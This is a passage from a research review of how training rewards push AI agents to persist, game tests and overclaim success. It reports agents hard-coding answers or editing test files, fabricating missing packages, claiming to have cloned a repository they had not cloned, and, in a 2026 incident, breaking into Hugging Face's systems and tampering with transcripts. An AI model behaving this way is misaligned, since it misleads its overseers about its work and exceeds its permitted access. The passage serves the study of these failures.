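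Greenblatt observed that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early, sometimes citing time constraints that didn't exist. This fits poorly with the prediction that outcome-only training makes agents use their whole budget. He suggests that its training may have included a penalty for length, or that runs which overflowed the context window failed. Either would reward stopping early, as the 5% risk does in the file-review example. Smyth and colleagues also cite controlled studies in which training on short episodes led agents to stop early even when they had more steps available.

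We therefore shouldn't expect persistence and overclaiming under the same conditions. If hidden tests catch unfinished work, the reward favours continuing until the task is done. If a grader reads only the report and extra steps carry some risk, the reward favours stopping and claiming success.

### Do agents stop gaming a task when they can report a problem?

Persistence is easiest to study on tasks that no agent can complete properly. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, contains coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so any agent that passes must have cheated. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) summarises its results for GPT-5. On simple tasks, an instruction to stop and report conflicting tests cut cheating from 92% to 1%. On whole-repository tasks, the same instruction lowered it only from 66% to 54%, but letting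 the agent ask for human intervention reduced it to 9%.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tried to separate the effect of prohibiting reward hacking from the effect of letting agents report to a human reviewer. Eight models attempted nine programming problems with faulty tests, most of which reject valid solutions. Each model attempted each problem five times per condition, for 360 runs per condition. A run counted as gamed if the agent hard-coded an answer or edited the test files. In some conditions, the agent had a tool for sending a report to the reviewer, and in some, its workspace contained a policy that prohibited both kinds of gaming.

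| Condition | Runs in which the agent gamed the tests |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A short instruction in the prompt not to game the tests | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Policy only | 9.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

With the policy and the tool together, only two Gemini models still gamed the tests. The agents also solved about as many problems as before (52.5%, compared with 50.6%), so they weren't using the tool to give up on problems they could have solved. They often noticed faults in the tests without reporting them. Across all 1,800 runs, the agents expressed a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments 44.3% of the time, but in their submitted answers only 11.8%.

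In the combined condition, the prompt included the sentence "Escalating a task is not considered failing to complete it." A binary reward would teach agents that reporting a problem does count as failure, so the drop in gaming is consistent with their having learned this from such a reward. But the prompt also described reporting as always preferable to gaming the tests, so an agent that simply follows instructions would behave the same way, whatever its training had rewarded. Gomez acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the advice that came with it.

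The drop may also look larger than it is. Gomez kept only models that had gamed at least 8% of their baseline runs, and a group chosen for high gaming rates will tend to have lower rates the next time. Of the 193 gamed runs in the four main conditions, 70 ended with a correct solution and an edited test file. Some of those agents may have been trying to repair a faulty test.

In a student project at Uppsala University, Matter found that Gomez's reporting tool made no difference on its own. The agents had to set up repositories that needed a package they couldn't legitimately obtain, so the tests could pass only if an agent invented a replacement. Without any safeguards, two models did this in all 32 runs. Adding the tool changed nothing, and neither model ever used it. Adding Gomez's policy as well stopped GPT-5.6 Luna in 11 of 16 runs but never stopped Qwen3.5-Plus. When the policy also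 explicitly prohibited homemade substitutes for missing packages, Luna never made one and Qwen did so in 2 of 16 runs.

In an earlier experiment without the reporting tool, one agent recalled a rule against substitutes and then wrote one anyway, reasoning that "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." The software around the agent also matters. In Repo2Run, a tool for setting up repositories, agents still cheated in 13 of 16 runs with the best safeguards. The cheating stopped in all 16 after Matter replaced the original prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests, and removed a reminder about the tests that appeared after every step. Some of the persistence therefore comes from the instructions agents are given, which a developer can change without retraining the model.

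The setup tools Repo2Run and SetupX marked most runs with fabricated packages as successful. If a developer used these results as a reward, an agent would get the same reward of 1 for fabricating a package as for installing the real one.

### What training has reinforced

The experiments with reporting tools changed only the agents' surroundings. To test whether rewards teach agents to persist and to claim completion, we need cases where a system learned from the score.

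Yang and colleagues describe two models that learned to claim success because a grader accepted the claim, though neither was a coding agent reporting on its own work. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success to that output, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the simulation more accurate. In SALMON, an assistant began to append statements that its answers were helpful or perfect, until its developers added a principle against judging its own performance. This doesn't work on every judge. Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which fixed, persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

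According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 made false claims about its own actions, and attributed them to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honestly admitting failure, much as Song and colleagues had mixed unanswerable problems into mathematics training. OpenAI could see how it had graded o3, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess.

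The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. We can't conclude that the remedy did nothing, because nobody has measured GPT-5.6 without it. The remedy also used impossible tasks, while the reviews were tedious but possible. A model could learn to admit that a task can't be done without learning to admit that it stopped halfway.

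In a smaller case, optimising on scores taught an agent to guess and to persist through instructions written in plain English. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *GEPA-Curator*, studied GEPA, a method that improves an agent without changing the model itself. A second language model reads the agent's failed attempts and rewrites the agent's prompt, and GEPA tests the new prompt on a batch of tasks before accepting it. The agent worked on GitLab, a website for managing code, and another language model judged whether it had succeeded.

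In one run, the judge scored some tasks inconsistently. At the tenth iteration, the optimiser told the agent to "perform a plausible generic action" rather than ask for clarification when a task didn't specify its target. Later, the agent claimed to have cloned a repository when it had only retrieved the command for doing so, and the judge accepted the claim because the agent had no terminal to run the command in. In the export task, the same instruction would lead the agent to guess without saying so.

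In another run, some tasks were nearly impossible because they didn't specify which project or group they meant. After the agent failed two of these, the optimiser added an instruction to search exhaustively. On another task, the agent had previously found a guide in five actions. With the new instruction, it went through menus and search pages until it had used all 30 actions, and never reached the guide. The method kept the instruction because the score for the whole batch rose from 8 to 9.

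These are single runs on a few dozen tasks. The language model that wrote the instructions may also have been biased towards action already, since the judge's written feedback had suggested browsing more widely. Still, Yu and colleagues could read exactly what the optimiser had changed, which is much harder when training changes a model's parameters.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) come closest to observing reinforcement learning produce the tendency. Working at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, they tested versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership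 wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise when it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks it when it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

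The two copies differ only in their documents, so beliefs about the grader caused the gap. Those beliefs had a much larger effect as the run went on. The pattern also held on average across 14 coding evaluations with more neutral choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions sided with the grader more often, but their choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed little.

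We can't conclude that training made o3 break more promises. Even the earlier version broke them more often before it had read any documents, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made both copies think more about honesty. The model's sensitivity to the grader did grow, but the experiment has no second run with a different reward. We therefore can't tell whether scoring only results caused the growth, or whether any long reinforcement-learning run would have made the model better at working out what its grader rewards.

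Training that taught a model to game tests had a clearer effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training.

A security incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the most serious example of the persistence problem. During an internal hacking evaluation, agents were given tasks that were impossible as configured. According to Gomez, they looked for workarounds instead of reporting the defects, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes and proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. It also found that, during a training run that had contributed to the model behind the incident, attempts to probe systems outside the permitted area had become more common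 and training had positively reinforced them. This is direct evidence that a reward strengthened the habit of continuing past a boundary.

Some of the agents kept working for days after they had the correct answer because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they got it. They also tried to tamper with those transcripts. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In the file-review example, checking the log makes a false report worthless only if the agent can't alter the log.
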